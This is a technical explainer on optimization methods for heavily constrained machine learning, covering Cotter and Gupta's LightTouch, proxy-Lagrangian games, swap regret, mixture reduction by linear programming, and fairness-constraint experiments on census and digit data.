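# Maya Gupta and Andrew Cotter's Optimization Theory for Heavily Constrained Learning

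## Constrained training as a game between two players

Heavily constrained learning trains a machine learning model to fit its data while satisfying many explicit requirements. A ranking model may have to score a video higher whenever the evidence in its favor grows. A lender's classifier may have to approve applicants from different groups at similar rates. Ordinary training minimizes a single number, usually the average error on the training examples, and does not include such requirements explicitly. Between 2015 and 2020, a group of researchers centered at Google, including Andrew Cotter and Maya Gupta, developed three methods for incorporating these requirements into training.

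The earliest of these methods, LightTouch, checks only a sample of the constraints at each training step. Cotter, Gupta and Pfeifer described it in a 2015 preprint, *A Light Touch for Heavily Constrained SGD*, and presented it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2016. That same year, in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, Goh, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues expressed practical goals such as fairness as constraints on a classifier's decisions over chosen datasets. Their algorithm handled only linear classifiers and scaled poorly beyond a handful of constraints.

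Two papers present the proxy-Lagrangian game, which handles constraints that have no useful gradient. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018), written for the 2019 conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT), sets out the theory. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), a journal article by seven authors including Gupta, covers the same theory with a much wider range of uses and experiments. *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) replaces a long list of multipliers with a learned function. Gupta did not co-write the ALT paper or the 2020 paper (ML Anthology, *Cotter, Andrew*).

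### Two kinds of constraint

All three methods start from the same problem:

minimize g₀(θ) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g₀ is the objective (typically the training error), and each gᵢ measures one requirement and is positive when the model violates it. A model is feasible if it satisfies all m requirements.

Monotonicity constraints can make m large. In their main experiment, Cotter and colleagues trained a model to predict which YouTube video a user would watch next, from 12 features that each gave evidence for a candidate video. Raising any one feature while holding the others fixed should never lower the score. The model was a lattice, a lookup table with one parameter for every combination of low and high feature values, so it had 2¹² = 4,096 parameters. Checking a constraint takes one comparison, between two entries that differ in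 a single feature. For each of the 12 features, there are 2,048 settings of the other eleven, which makes 24,576 constraints.

Evaluating even one rate constraint exactly means running the model over a whole dataset. A rate is the share of some dataset that a classifier labels positive or negative, and a rate constraint limits a weighted sum of such shares. In the preprint of the journal article, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) list many goals that fit this form. A company that will mail catalogs to 10% of its customers can require the classifier to pick out 10%. A school lunch program can require it to find at least 95% of the neediest students. A rate constraint can also limit churn, the share of decisions that change when a new classifier replaces an old one. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues expected practical problems to have somewhere between 2 and 1,000 of these constraints, far fewer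 than the lattice has.

Rates are also unsuited to the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes many small steps, each in a direction estimated from a few examples. It relies on the gradient, which measures how a small change in θ would change the rate. But a small change in θ usually moves no example across the classifier's decision threshold, so the rate stays the same. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, the rate jumps by 0.001 when one example switches sides. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even when the constraint is badly violated.

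### Why not a penalty?

Instead of imposing constraints, practitioners often add each requirement to the objective with a weight cᵢ chosen in advance, minimizing g₀(θ) + c₁g₁(θ) + … + cₘgₘ(θ). Cotter and colleagues object that these weights have to be found and that they interact in unexpected ways, especially when the goals refer to different datasets. They write that a constraint "has absolute meaning". Requiring 80% recall in India (catching 80% of the actual positives there) means the same thing whether it is the only requirement or one of a hundred. They present this as a lesson from practice and report no experiment that isolates it.

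Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in *Position*. They took a small classification task from the journal article and required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They then tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest got the average no higher than 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they instead let the coefficient adjust during training, with the same 20 values as step sizes, 15 of the 20 runs ended at the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty coefficient that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well have found a working coefficient, so the result concerns the work of tuning, which can be considerable because each trial is a full training run. In another example, where half of a network's parameters had to be removed, a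 bisection search took seven runs.

Gupta and Cotter also argue that constraints improve accountability. Lowering a penalty's coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see a change from "at least 70%" to "at least 65%". They concede that penalties suit soft preferences with no natural threshold. They also concede that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data, but this is true of penalties as well.

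Ramirez and colleagues' criticism does not apply to LightTouch, even though its penalty weight, γ, is fixed. LightTouch multiplies γ by the amount of violation, max(0, gᵢ(θ)), so it gives no credit for satisfying a constraint by more than required. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations.

### The Lagrangian game

The Lagrangian looks like the penalized objective, except that the weights are free to move:

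L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights λᵢ are the Lagrange multipliers. One can read training as a game in which the θ-player picks a model to make L small and the λ-player picks multipliers to make L large. Whatever one gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Both "players" are just update rules inside the training loop. In the common version, the θ-player takes a gradient step downhill on L, and the λ-player sets

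λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η gᵢ(θ)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier on a violated constraint grows, and the multiplier on a constraint with slack shrinks toward zero. Setting η to zero freezes the weights and gives back the fixed penalty.

A pair (θ*, λ*) from which neither player can gain by moving alone is a pure Nash equilibrium, and its θ* solves the original problem. Every constraint must hold at θ*, because the λ-player could otherwise gain by raising the multiplier on a violated one. If a constraint has slack, its multiplier must be zero, or the λ-player would gain by lowering it. Every product λᵢ*gᵢ(θ*) is therefore zero, and L(θ*, λ*) equals g₀(θ*). For any other feasible model θ, the constraint terms are zero or negative, so g₀(θ) ≥ L(θ, λ*). The θ-player cannot improve on θ*, so L(θ, λ*) ≥ L(θ*, λ*) = g₀(θ*), and therefore no feasible model has a lower g₀ than θ*.

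Such a pair may not exist unless the problem is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the objective and constraints are convex, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees an equilibrium. For example, suppose the problem is to minimize (θ − 1)² on the interval [0, 1] subject to θ ≤ 1/2. The θ-player's best reply to a multiplier λ is 1 − λ/2, which falls from 1 to 1/2 as λ rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the reply equals the limit of 1/2, and neither player can gain by moving. LightTouch assumes convexity throughout, which holds for the lattice ranking problem but not for neural networks.

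### An example with no stable pair

Keep the interval and the constraint, but change the objective to −θ². The best feasible model is θ = 1/2, with a score of −1/4. The Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = −θ² + λ(θ − 1/2).

For every λ this curve bends downward, so its lowest point lies at one end of the interval. The θ-player never has a reason to choose 1/2:

| λ | L at θ = 0 | L at θ = 1/2 | L at θ = 1 | Best reply |
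|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −3/4 | 1 |
| 1 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| 3/2 | −3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

If the θ-player picks 1, the constraint is violated and the λ-player raises λ. Once λ passes 1, the best reply jumps to 0. The constraint then has slack, so the λ-player lowers λ until the best reply returns to 1. At λ = 1 the θ-player is indifferent between 0 and 1, but either choice gives the λ-player a reason to change λ, so no single pair of θ and λ is stable. The correct answer, θ = 1/2, is the worst possible reply to λ = 1.

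Cotter and colleagues make the same point in the ALT paper with a concave objective on a rectangle and three linear constraints that restrict the feasible region to a triangle. The θ-player always chooses a corner of the rectangle, and all four corners are infeasible.

The trouble also appears in realistic training. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) trained a model under several fairness constraints and tracked the constraints after the model's accuracy had settled. All but one of the constraints were each violated in 30 to 45% of the iterations. At least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary moment would most likely have produced an infeasible model.

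### Mixed equilibrium

A stable solution exists again if the players may randomize. Suppose the θ-player draws 0 or 1 with equal probability while the λ-player holds λ at 1. Both draws give L = −1/2, the lowest value available at λ = 1, so the θ-player cannot improve. The constraint function θ − 1/2 averages to zero over the two draws, so changing λ does not change the expected value of L. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which a player may choose a probability distribution instead of a single value. For a classifier, this means a randomized model that stores several sets of parameters and draws one for each prediction.

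The mixture scores −1/2 on average, better than the −1/4 of the best single feasible model, because it meets the constraint only on average. Half the draws give θ = 1, which exceeds the limit by 1/2, and no draw is close to the limit. Meeting the constraint on average may be good enough when it applies to the share of applicants approved over many decisions, but it is inadequate if every model in use has to comply.

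An approximate equilibrium is enough for training. The ALT paper considers T rounds of play and a model drawn uniformly from the T choices of θ, with the λ-player restricted to multipliers that sum to at most R. If the two players' sequences of choices are within ε of a mixed equilibrium, Cotter and colleagues prove that the expected objective is at most ε above that of the best feasible model. The expected violation of each constraint is at most ε/(R − Λ), where Λ is the sum of the multipliers averaged over the rounds. This second bound is useful only if Λ is well below R. If some model satisfies every constraint with a margin s, then Λ ≤ (ε + B)/s, where B is the range of the objective, so Λ is well below R when R is large enough.

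In the −θ² example, B is 1 and θ = 0 gives a margin of 1/2, so Λ can be at most 2 + 2ε. With R = 4, the expected violation is at most ε/(2 − 2ε), or about half of ε. A mixture of thousands of models would be unwieldy, but the same paper shows how to reduce a mixture of T models to at most m + 1. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses an approximate mixed equilibrium to analyze the training of fair classifiers with more than two classes.

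### Avoiding randomization

Later work found conditions, such as a rich model class, under which a single model is enough. The duality gap is the distance between the best feasible score and the value the Lagrangian game can guarantee, and it is 1/4 in the −θ² example. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) bounds this gap by a quantity proportional to ν, the error with which the model class can approximate any function in a larger, idealized class. A large neural network can make ν small. Even when the gap is small, the trained model may be infeasible, because the θ-player may have several equally good replies and only some of them may satisfy the constraints, as with 0 and 1 above. Elenter and colleagues bounded the constraint violation of every such reply, again in terms of ν. They assume losses that are convex in the model's outputs, as squared error and other common losses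 are. Their result does not cover the −θ² example, because that objective is concave even if θ itself is treated as the output.

Another solution is to change the game with the augmented Lagrangian, a 1969 method that adds a quadratic penalty for violating a constraint. For −θ², the added term near the limit is (q/2)(θ − 1/2)², and any coefficient q above 2 outweighs the objective's downward curvature. With q = 4 and λ = 1, the θ-player's loss is −1/8 at θ = 0, −1/4 at θ = 1/2 and 0 at θ = 1. The best reply is 1/2, the constraint holds exactly, and the pair is stable.

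Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, study a popular way of damping the multiplier updates, which uses the latest change in the constraint violation as well as the violation itself. They show that it has the same effect as the augmented Lagrangian method when each player takes one gradient step at a time. Ramirez and colleagues tried the damped version on a concave problem much like this one, where plain gradient updates fail to converge, and it found the correct solution at all eight constraint levels they tested. The general guarantee requires training to start close enough to a solution and the constraints to be twice differentiable. A rate constraint is flat almost everywhere, so squaring it still gives the θ-player no slope to follow.

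## How LightTouch samples constraints

### The cost of projection

The standard way to keep SGD feasible is projected SGD. Each gradient step may move θ outside the feasible set, so the algorithm then moves it to the nearest feasible point. Finding that point is itself an optimization problem involving all m constraints. For linear constraints on d parameters, a general-purpose solver takes time on the order of (dm)^(3/2), whereas checking all m constraints takes at most about dm. With the YouTube lattice's 4,096 parameters and 24,576 constraints, one projection takes about 10,000 times as long as checking every constraint once. When Cotter and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf solver on that problem, each projection took nearly four minutes. Their training runs lasted millions of steps, and a million such projections would take more than seven years.

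Frank–Wolfe methods replace the projection with a simpler task, minimizing a linear function over the feasible set, but this still involves every constraint at every step. The guarantee for the online version also requires on the order of 1/ε³ steps to come within ε of the best feasible score, compared with 1/ε² for projected SGD.

In 2012 Mahdavi and colleagues showed that a single projection at the end of training can be enough. Cotter and colleagues adapted their idea into a baseline called FullTouch, which minimizes

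h(θ) = g₀(θ) + γ max(0, g₁(θ), …, gₘ(θ)).

FullTouch penalizes only the most-violated constraint, so each step needs the gradient of just one constraint. After the last step, it averages the values of θ from all steps and projects the average onto the feasible set. A user who can tolerate small violations may skip this projection. The number of steps depends on m only through γ, but finding the most-violated constraint requires checking all m constraints at every step.

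### How large must the penalty be?

If γ is too small, the minimizer of h may be infeasible, because violating a constraint can lower the objective by more than the penalty adds. Let K be the most that g₀ can change per unit of distance, and let ρ be the smallest slope of max gᵢ(θ) on the boundary of the feasible set. If a model is at distance r from the feasible set, its objective is at most Kr lower than that of its projection onto the set, while its penalty is at least γρr. When γ > K/ρ, h is therefore larger for the infeasible model than for its projection. A model whose h is within ε of the minimum is then at most ε/(γρ − K) from the feasible set.

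The slope ρ can be much smaller than the slope of any single constraint. Where several constraints meet, ρ has to hold for every weighted average of their gradients, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Cotter and colleagues give two examples in which every constraint has a gradient of length 1:

- Box constraints keep each of d parameters between −1 and 1. At a corner of the box, d constraints meet at right angles, and the average of their gradients has length 1/√d. The penalty weight must exceed √d K.
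- Ordering constraints require θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θ_d. When all d − 1 of them are tight, each parameter in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends survive in the average. Its length is 1/(d − 1), and the weight must exceed (d − 1)K.

With 4,096 parameters, the thresholds are 64K for the box and 4,095K for the ordering. Some finite weight always works if a model satisfies every constraint with a margin s, because ρ is then at least s/D, where D is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. But large weights increase the guaranteed number of steps, whose leading term grows with γ². Cotter and colleagues recommend choosing γ by experiment. On the YouTube problem, they tried powers of four and chose γ = 1.

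### One step of LightTouch

FullTouch checks m constraints in order to use one. LightTouch instead learns which constraints are likely to be the most violated. It starts from the fact that the penalty max(0, g₁(θ), …, gₘ(θ)) equals the largest value of

p₁ max(0, g₁(θ)) + … + pₘ max(0, gₘ(θ))

over all lists of probabilities p that sum to 1, since the largest value comes from putting all the probability on the most-violated constraint. Training becomes a game like the Lagrangian one, with γpᵢ in place of the multiplier λᵢ and the total of the multipliers fixed at γ.

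LightTouch begins with equal probabilities and checks every constraint once, storing the violations as remembered values μ₁, …, μₘ. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Estimate the gradient of g₀ from one or a few training examples.
2. Draw one constraint at random according to p. If the model violates it, add γ times its gradient to the gradient of g₀. Move θ a small distance downhill.
3. Choose k constraints uniformly at random, ignoring p, and measure how much the model violates each.
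4. Estimate all m violations. For a constraint outside the sample, the estimate is the remembered μᵢ. For one in the sample, it is μᵢ plus m/k times the difference between the new measurement and μᵢ. Then replace μᵢ with the new measurement.
5. Multiply each pᵢ by exp(ηγ × the estimated violation), where η is the step size, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

At the end, LightTouch averages the values of θ and projects once, as FullTouch does.

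The factor m/k makes the estimates correct on average even though each constraint is rarely sampled, but it also makes them noisy. LightTouch uses remembered values to reduce this noise. Suppose m/k is 256 and the model violates some constraint by 0.50. The estimate averages 0.50 with or without memory. Without memory, it is 0 in most steps and 128 when the constraint is sampled. With a remembered value of 0.49, it is 0.49 in most steps and 3.05 when the constraint is sampled.

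Cotter and colleagues calculate that sampling one constraint at a time without memory would make the number of steps grow with m². With memory, the noise depends on how out of date the remembered values are. Over T steps, with high probability, every constraint is measured again within about (m/k) ln(mT) steps. The step size is proportional to 1/√T, so the model changes little in that time, and the noise affects only a lower-order term of the bound. The technique comes from SVRG, which Johnson and Zhang published in 2013 to reduce noise in ordinary SGD.

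The multiplicative update in step 5 reduces the effect on the bound of the violations themselves, which could be large even if LightTouch measured them perfectly. If LightTouch updated p by adding a multiple of the violations, as SGD would, the bound would depend on the Euclidean norm of the vector of violations. For a model that violated all m = 24,576 constraints by 1, that norm would be √m, or about 157. With the multiplicative update, the bound depends instead on the largest violation, which is 1 in this example, and m appears in the leading term only as a factor of ln m, about 10.

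The theoretical value of k falls as the planned run gets longer. Cotter and colleagues' practical version sets the sample sizes at each step from running estimates of noise and computing time, so LightTouch checks many constraints early in training and few later.

For strongly convex objectives, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, they propose a variant called MidTouch that checks every constraint in a first phase and only two per step in a second. The number of checks it needs to bring the expected squared distance from the optimum below ε has a leading term of (ln m)/ε, compared with m/ε for FullTouch, but also a lower-order term that grows with m³.

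### How many checks the bounds allow

For an objective that is convex but not strongly convex, the bounds on the total number of constraint checks, keeping only m and ε, are

FullTouch: m/ε²

LightTouch: (ln m)/ε² + m(ln m)^(3/2)/ε^(3/2).

For example, with m = 24,576 and all the constants set to 1, LightTouch's bound is the smaller one only when ε is below about 0.001. At ε = 10⁻⁶ it is about 31 times smaller, but the term proportional to m still makes up nearly all of LightTouch's bound. The full advantage, a factor of m/ln m or about 2,400, appears only at far smaller values of ε.

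The missing constants could easily reverse the comparison. FullTouch's bound contains D², while the leading term of LightTouch's contains D⁴. In the YouTube experiment, each parameter could range from −10 to 10, which gives a diameter D of 1,280, so the extra D² is about 1.6 million and outweighs the factor of 2,400. Both bounds may be very loose, so measured counts are better evidence for LightTouch than the theory is.

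Later theory also suggests that the term proportional to m could be smaller. In *Thinking Inside the Ball*, Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2021) minimize the largest of N convex functions. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε^(8/3) evaluations, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on N. FullTouch's h is the largest of m + 1 convex functions (g₀ and each g₀ + γgᵢ), so their result applies if g₀ can be computed exactly. That is a serious condition on a large dataset, because every evaluation then requires a pass over all the examples. Their 1/ε^(8/3) term also exceeds LightTouch's whole bound when ε is small enough.

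### The YouTube experiment

Cotter and colleagues tested LightTouch on the video ranking problem with a proprietary dataset of 612,587 training pairs. Each pair came from a user who had just watched one video and clicked on another in a list of suggestions. The pair consisted of the clicked video and the one listed immediately before it, each described by the 12 features. The model had to score the clicked video higher while obeying the monotonicity constraints.

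They compared LightTouch with FullTouch and with ApproxSGD, a version of projected SGD that uses a fast approximate projection designed for these constraints. The three made similar progress per step, with ApproxSGD slightly ahead and LightTouch slightly behind. FullTouch was nearly feasible after roughly 10,000 steps, while LightTouch needed perhaps 100,000. But LightTouch came close to the best training loss with less than a tenth as many constraint checks as FullTouch.

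The savings did not carry over to running time. Both methods were much faster than ApproxSGD, but FullTouch stayed slightly ahead of LightTouch until both had almost converged. This is because Step 5 changes all m probabilities, so LightTouch performs on the order of m arithmetic operations per step however few constraints it checks. Checking a monotonicity constraint takes a single comparison, so FullTouch can check all 24,576 with a similar amount of computation.

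Cotter and colleagues had already reduced this overhead for the timed comparison by dividing the 24,576 constraints into 96 groups of 256 and treating the largest violation in each group as one constraint. LightTouch then had only 96 probabilities to update, but each check took 256 comparisons, which offset part of the savings from sampling. They expected LightTouch to win if there were more constraints or if each took longer to check, which is plausible but untested in their paper. The experiment covers one dataset and reports only training loss.

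### Sampling without the bookkeeping

In *Adaptive Constraint Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods in Constrained Optimization*, Müller, Dimitrieski and colleagues (2026) remove the overhead by dropping the probability distribution. Their method keeps a set of constraints that the model has recently violated or nearly violated. In their experiments, each step drew a constraint from this set half the time and from the full list otherwise. A constraint enters the set when a check finds a violation and leaves after enough consecutive checks find none. The average bookkeeping per step does not depend on m.

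Müller and colleagues tested the method on synthetic convex problems with 100 parameters and between 200,000 and a million linear constraints. After the same number of steps, it typically ended about 100 times closer to the optimum than uniform sampling did, and it added less than 10% to the running time. In a second test, learning a safety condition for a simple model of a car, the largest remaining violation was up to ten times smaller than with uniform sampling. These results make the method a promising replacement for LightTouch on problems like the YouTube one, where checking constraints takes little computation. However, they compared it only with uniform sampling and left the proof of convergence to a later paper.

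*Randomized Feasibility Methods for Constrained Optimization with Adaptive Step Sizes* (Chakraborty and Nedić, 2026) gives methods that don't require choosing γ. They follow each step on the objective with a series of small corrections. Each correction draws a constraint uniformly and moves the parameters if the model violates it, by an amount based on the size of the violation and the constraint's slope. The method for general convex objectives also sets its own step sizes and comes within about 1/√T of the best score after T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. But it draws more constraints per step as training goes on, and a constant in the analysis grows in proportion to m under uniform sampling. It also uses exact gradients of the objective, while LightTouch can estimate them from a few examples at a time.

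For strongly convex objectives with linear constraints, Li, Grigas and Atamtürk (2022), in *New Penalized Stochastic Gradient Methods for Linearly Constrained Strongly Convex Optimization*, use a smooth penalty and reach an expected distance of ε from the optimum in about 1/√ε steps, up to logarithmic factors. MidTouch's leading term for the same distance is (ln m)/ε². Their algorithm can also identify constraints that have no effect at the optimum and permanently discard them during training.

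### Convexity and rate constraints

LightTouch and MidTouch assume convexity. Without it, the average of many values of θ could be worse than any of them, and the argument for a sufficient γ fails. *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends constraint sampling to weakly convex functions, which become convex after one adds a large enough quadratic. Its algorithm checks a fixed number of constraints per step and, like LightTouch, keeps earlier measurements. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps and finds only a point close to one that approximately satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, so a much better feasible model may exist elsewhere.

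Rate constraints are poorly suited to sampling even when the model is simple. In the journal article, Cotter and colleagues write that sampling works well for "many cheap sparse constraints", "unlike for rate constraints". A sparse constraint, such as a monotonicity constraint, involves only a few parameters. A rate depends on every parameter, so checking it takes a lot of computation. LightTouch has little to gain on a problem with five rate constraints, even though the slow checks make its bookkeeping negligible, because it can skip few constraints and each one it does check still takes a full pass over a dataset.

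Instead of sampling constraints, one could sample the data inside each constraint. Gharehmohammadlou and Boob (2026) do this in *Variance-reduced First-order Methods for Finite-sum Function Constrained Convex Optimization* for constraints that are averages over many examples, occasionally making a full pass over the data to correct the estimates. Their method requires each example's contribution to be convex and smooth, but in a rate constraint that contribution jumps between 0 and 1. A rate's gradient is also almost always zero, so step 2 of LightTouch would add nothing to the gradient of g₀.

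## The proxy-Lagrangian and randomized models

A rate constraint gives SGD no usable gradient, but this is a problem only for the θ-player, which needs the gradient of each constraint to update θ. The λ-player needs only the constraint's value, which comes from counting the classifier's decisions. In the ALT paper, Cotter and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with functions that have usable gradients for the θ-player and keep the originals for the λ-player. They credit Seungil You, a coauthor of the journal article, with first asking whether one could relax the constraints for the θ-player alone.

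### Separate functions for the two players

A proxy constraint g̃ᵢ is a function that is never smaller than gᵢ and has a useful gradient. For rates, the usual choice is the hinge. Suppose a constraint limits the share of negative examples that the classifier labels positive. An example with score f adds 1 to the count if f is above zero and 0 otherwise. The hinge, max(0, 1 + f), is at least as large in both cases and slopes upward from f = −1. But it can overstate the rate considerably. An example with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, although the classifier labels it negative, and one with a score of 3 adds 4 instead of 1.

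The θ-player minimizes one function and the λ-player maximizes another:

L_θ(θ, λ) = λ₀g₀(θ) + λ₁g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘg̃ₘ(θ)

L_λ(θ, λ) = λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ)

Together these form the proxy-Lagrangian. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the first, λ₀, applies to the objective. Since λ₀ does not appear in L_λ, weight on the objective adds nothing to the λ-player's payoff. When the model violates a constraint, the λ-player gains by moving weight from the objective to that constraint. When every constraint has slack, the λ-player's best choice is λ₀ = 1. A high λ₀ therefore suggests that the model in that round was feasible.

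Earlier work often used the hinge for both players, which is simpler. The λ-player then enforces the hinge version of the constraint, which can be much stricter than the rate a law or policy specifies.

### Why the λ-player needs low swap regret

Because the two players have different functions, the game is no longer zero-sum. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete even when each player has finitely many options, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Cotter and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. Over T rounds, the θ-player must have low external regret, meaning that no single fixed θ would have done much better against the same sequence of λ. The λ-player must have low swap regret, meaning that no fixed rule for moving the weight on one coordinate to another would have done much better. After training, the randomized model draws the θ from round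 t with probability proportional to λ₀ in that round.

A small example with two constraints shows why low external regret is not enough for the λ-player:

| Round | Where λ puts all its weight | g₁(θ) | g₂(θ) | L_λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objective | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Constraint 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The λ-player's average payoff is 0.1. Any fixed λ would have averaged 0, so its external regret is negative. Yet only round 1 has weight on the objective, so the final model is the one from round 1, which violates constraint 1 by 0.2. The player's swap regret is positive, however, because moving the objective's weight to constraint 1 and leaving round 2 unchanged would have raised the average payoff to 0.2.

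The feasibility proof applies the same swap in general. Moving the objective's weight to constraint i would raise the λ-player's average payoff by the average of λ₀gᵢ(θ) over the rounds. If the swap regret is at most ε_λ, this average is also at most ε_λ. Dividing it by λ̄₀, the average of λ₀, gives the expected value of gᵢ under the randomized model, so

E[gᵢ(θ)] ≤ ε_λ/λ̄₀ for every constraint i.

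In the example, ε_λ is 0.1 and λ̄₀ is 1/2, so the bound is 0.2, exactly the violation that occurred.

The bound on the objective uses a different swap. Moving all the weight to the objective would earn the λ-player zero, so its actual average payoff is at least −ε_λ. The proxies are at least as large as the constraints, so they add at least −ε_λ to the θ-player's average loss. Comparing that loss with the loss of θ*, the best model that satisfies all the proxies, gives

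E[g₀(θ)] ≤ g₀(θ*) + (ε_θ + ε_λ)/λ̄₀,

where ε_θ is the θ-player's external regret. If some model satisfies every proxy with margin s, then λ̄₀ is at least (s − ε_θ − ε_λ)/(s + B), where B is again the range of the objective. With B = 1, s = 0.1 and very small regrets, λ̄₀ is at least about 0.09, and the expected violation is at most about 11 times ε_λ.

### Limits of the guarantee

As in the Lagrangian game, the constraints hold only on average over the mixture. The benchmark θ* also has to satisfy the proxies, and this requirement may exclude much better models that satisfy the original constraints. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that using the proxies for both players would give an equally strong overall guarantee, so the argument for having the λ-player use the original constraints depends on experiments.

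Their proof that training reaches low regret requires g₀ and the proxies to be convex, though the original constraints can be non-convex and discontinuous, as rates are. A second version drops convexity but assumes an oracle that can nearly minimize any weighted sum of the functions. Anyone with such an oracle could use it on the original constraints and would not need proxies. In practice, people run SGD on a neural network as though the problem were convex, and the paper offers no guarantee for this.

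Keeping swap regret low also takes a lot of memory and computation when there are many constraints. The λ-player keeps a matrix with m + 1 rows and m + 1 columns, in which each column is a probability distribution over the places where one coordinate's weight could move. Every round, it sets λ to a distribution that the matrix leaves unchanged, then multiplies the entry in row j and column i by exp(ηλᵢgⱼ(θ)), with gⱼ(θ) taken as zero for the objective's row, and rescales each column to sum to 1. The matrix has 25 entries for four constraints and would have about 604 million for the 24,576 constraints of the YouTube lattice. The bound on ε_λ is proportional to the square root of (m + 1) ln(m + 1)/T, so the lattice would also need about 31,000 times as many rounds as a problem with four constraints to reach the same bound.

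### Reducing the mixture to m + 1 models

To shrink the mixture, Cotter and colleagues evaluate the objective and the original constraints for each of the T candidate models from training, and then choose new probabilities p₁, …, p_T by solving a linear program:

minimize p₁g₀(θ⁽¹⁾) + … + p_T g₀(θ⁽ᵀ⁾)

subject to p₁gᵢ(θ⁽¹⁾) + … + p_T gᵢ(θ⁽ᵀ⁾) ≤ ε for every i,

with the probabilities nonnegative and summing to 1. If ε is the violation bound for the original mixture, that mixture is one of the allowed solutions, so the best solution has an objective at least as good.

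A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a vertex, or corner, of the allowed region. In T dimensions, at least T of the conditions must hold with equality at a vertex. One of these equalities is that the probabilities sum to 1, and at most m come from the constraint limits. At least T − m − 1 must therefore come from the conditions pₜ ≥ 0, so at least T − m − 1 probabilities are zero and at most m + 1 models have nonzero probability. This limit cannot be lower in general, because the −θ² example has one constraint and needs two models.

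The linear program is also useful when training has no guarantee, because it only needs the candidates to include a few good models. Cotter and colleagues suggest thinning the candidates first if there are too many, and using bisection to find the smallest ε that any mixture of them can meet.

### Experiments on income and digits

To test the proxies, Cotter and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the Adult dataset, which consists of census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They imposed four equal-opportunity constraints. Among people who do earn that much, the share of women whom the classifier labels positive had to be at least 95% of the share for everyone, and likewise for men, Black people and white people. Each run saved 100 candidate models. The table shows test results, with the last two rows after the linear program:

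| Training | Models | Error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for both players | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Hinge for the θ-player only | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

Giving both players the hinge raised the ratio for Black people to 111%, well above the requirement, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. When only the θ-player used proxies, the classifier was as accurate as the unconstrained one. It met all four constraints on the training data but narrowly missed two on the test data, whereas the version with the hinge for both players had enough margin to meet them there too. The linear program improved both mixtures, which had errors of 16.3% and 14.4% when they used all 100 models. These results are good evidence that the hinge can be far too strict, but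 they come from one dataset and from linear models, for which the objective and proxies are convex.

A second experiment used the ordinary Lagrangian to minimize the worst error across four corrupted versions of the MNIST handwritten digits. The linear program kept a single neural network. Its test errors were 1.62 to 1.67%, compared with 1.75 to 1.92% for a network trained on the combined data.

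### Constraints on new data

The two narrow misses on the Adult test data are a form of overfitting. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues reduce this overfitting in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019) by giving the two players different data. The θ-player fits the model on a training set, and the λ-player measures the constraints on a separate validation set, much as practitioners choose a learning rate on unseen data. The players again have different functions, so the swap-regret argument still applies.

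The resulting bound on constraint violations does not depend on the model's complexity. If the λ-player can use only a finite grid of weights, and the θ-player responds to each λ with a model that depends only on the training set, then the list of possible models is fixed before the validation set is used. The length of that list depends on m and the grid spacing, not on the number of model parameters. With n validation examples, the gap between validation and true violations is on the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The proofs assume either an oracle or strong convexity, but the experiments used simpler algorithms without these guarantees.

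Cotter and colleagues compared the method with training both players on all the data. These are test results for their proxy-Lagrangian version, averaged over 100 random splits, where a negative violation means slack:

| Dataset | Error, shared data | Error, split data | Largest violation, shared | Largest violation, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 17.3% | 19.9% | 0.022 | −0.008 |
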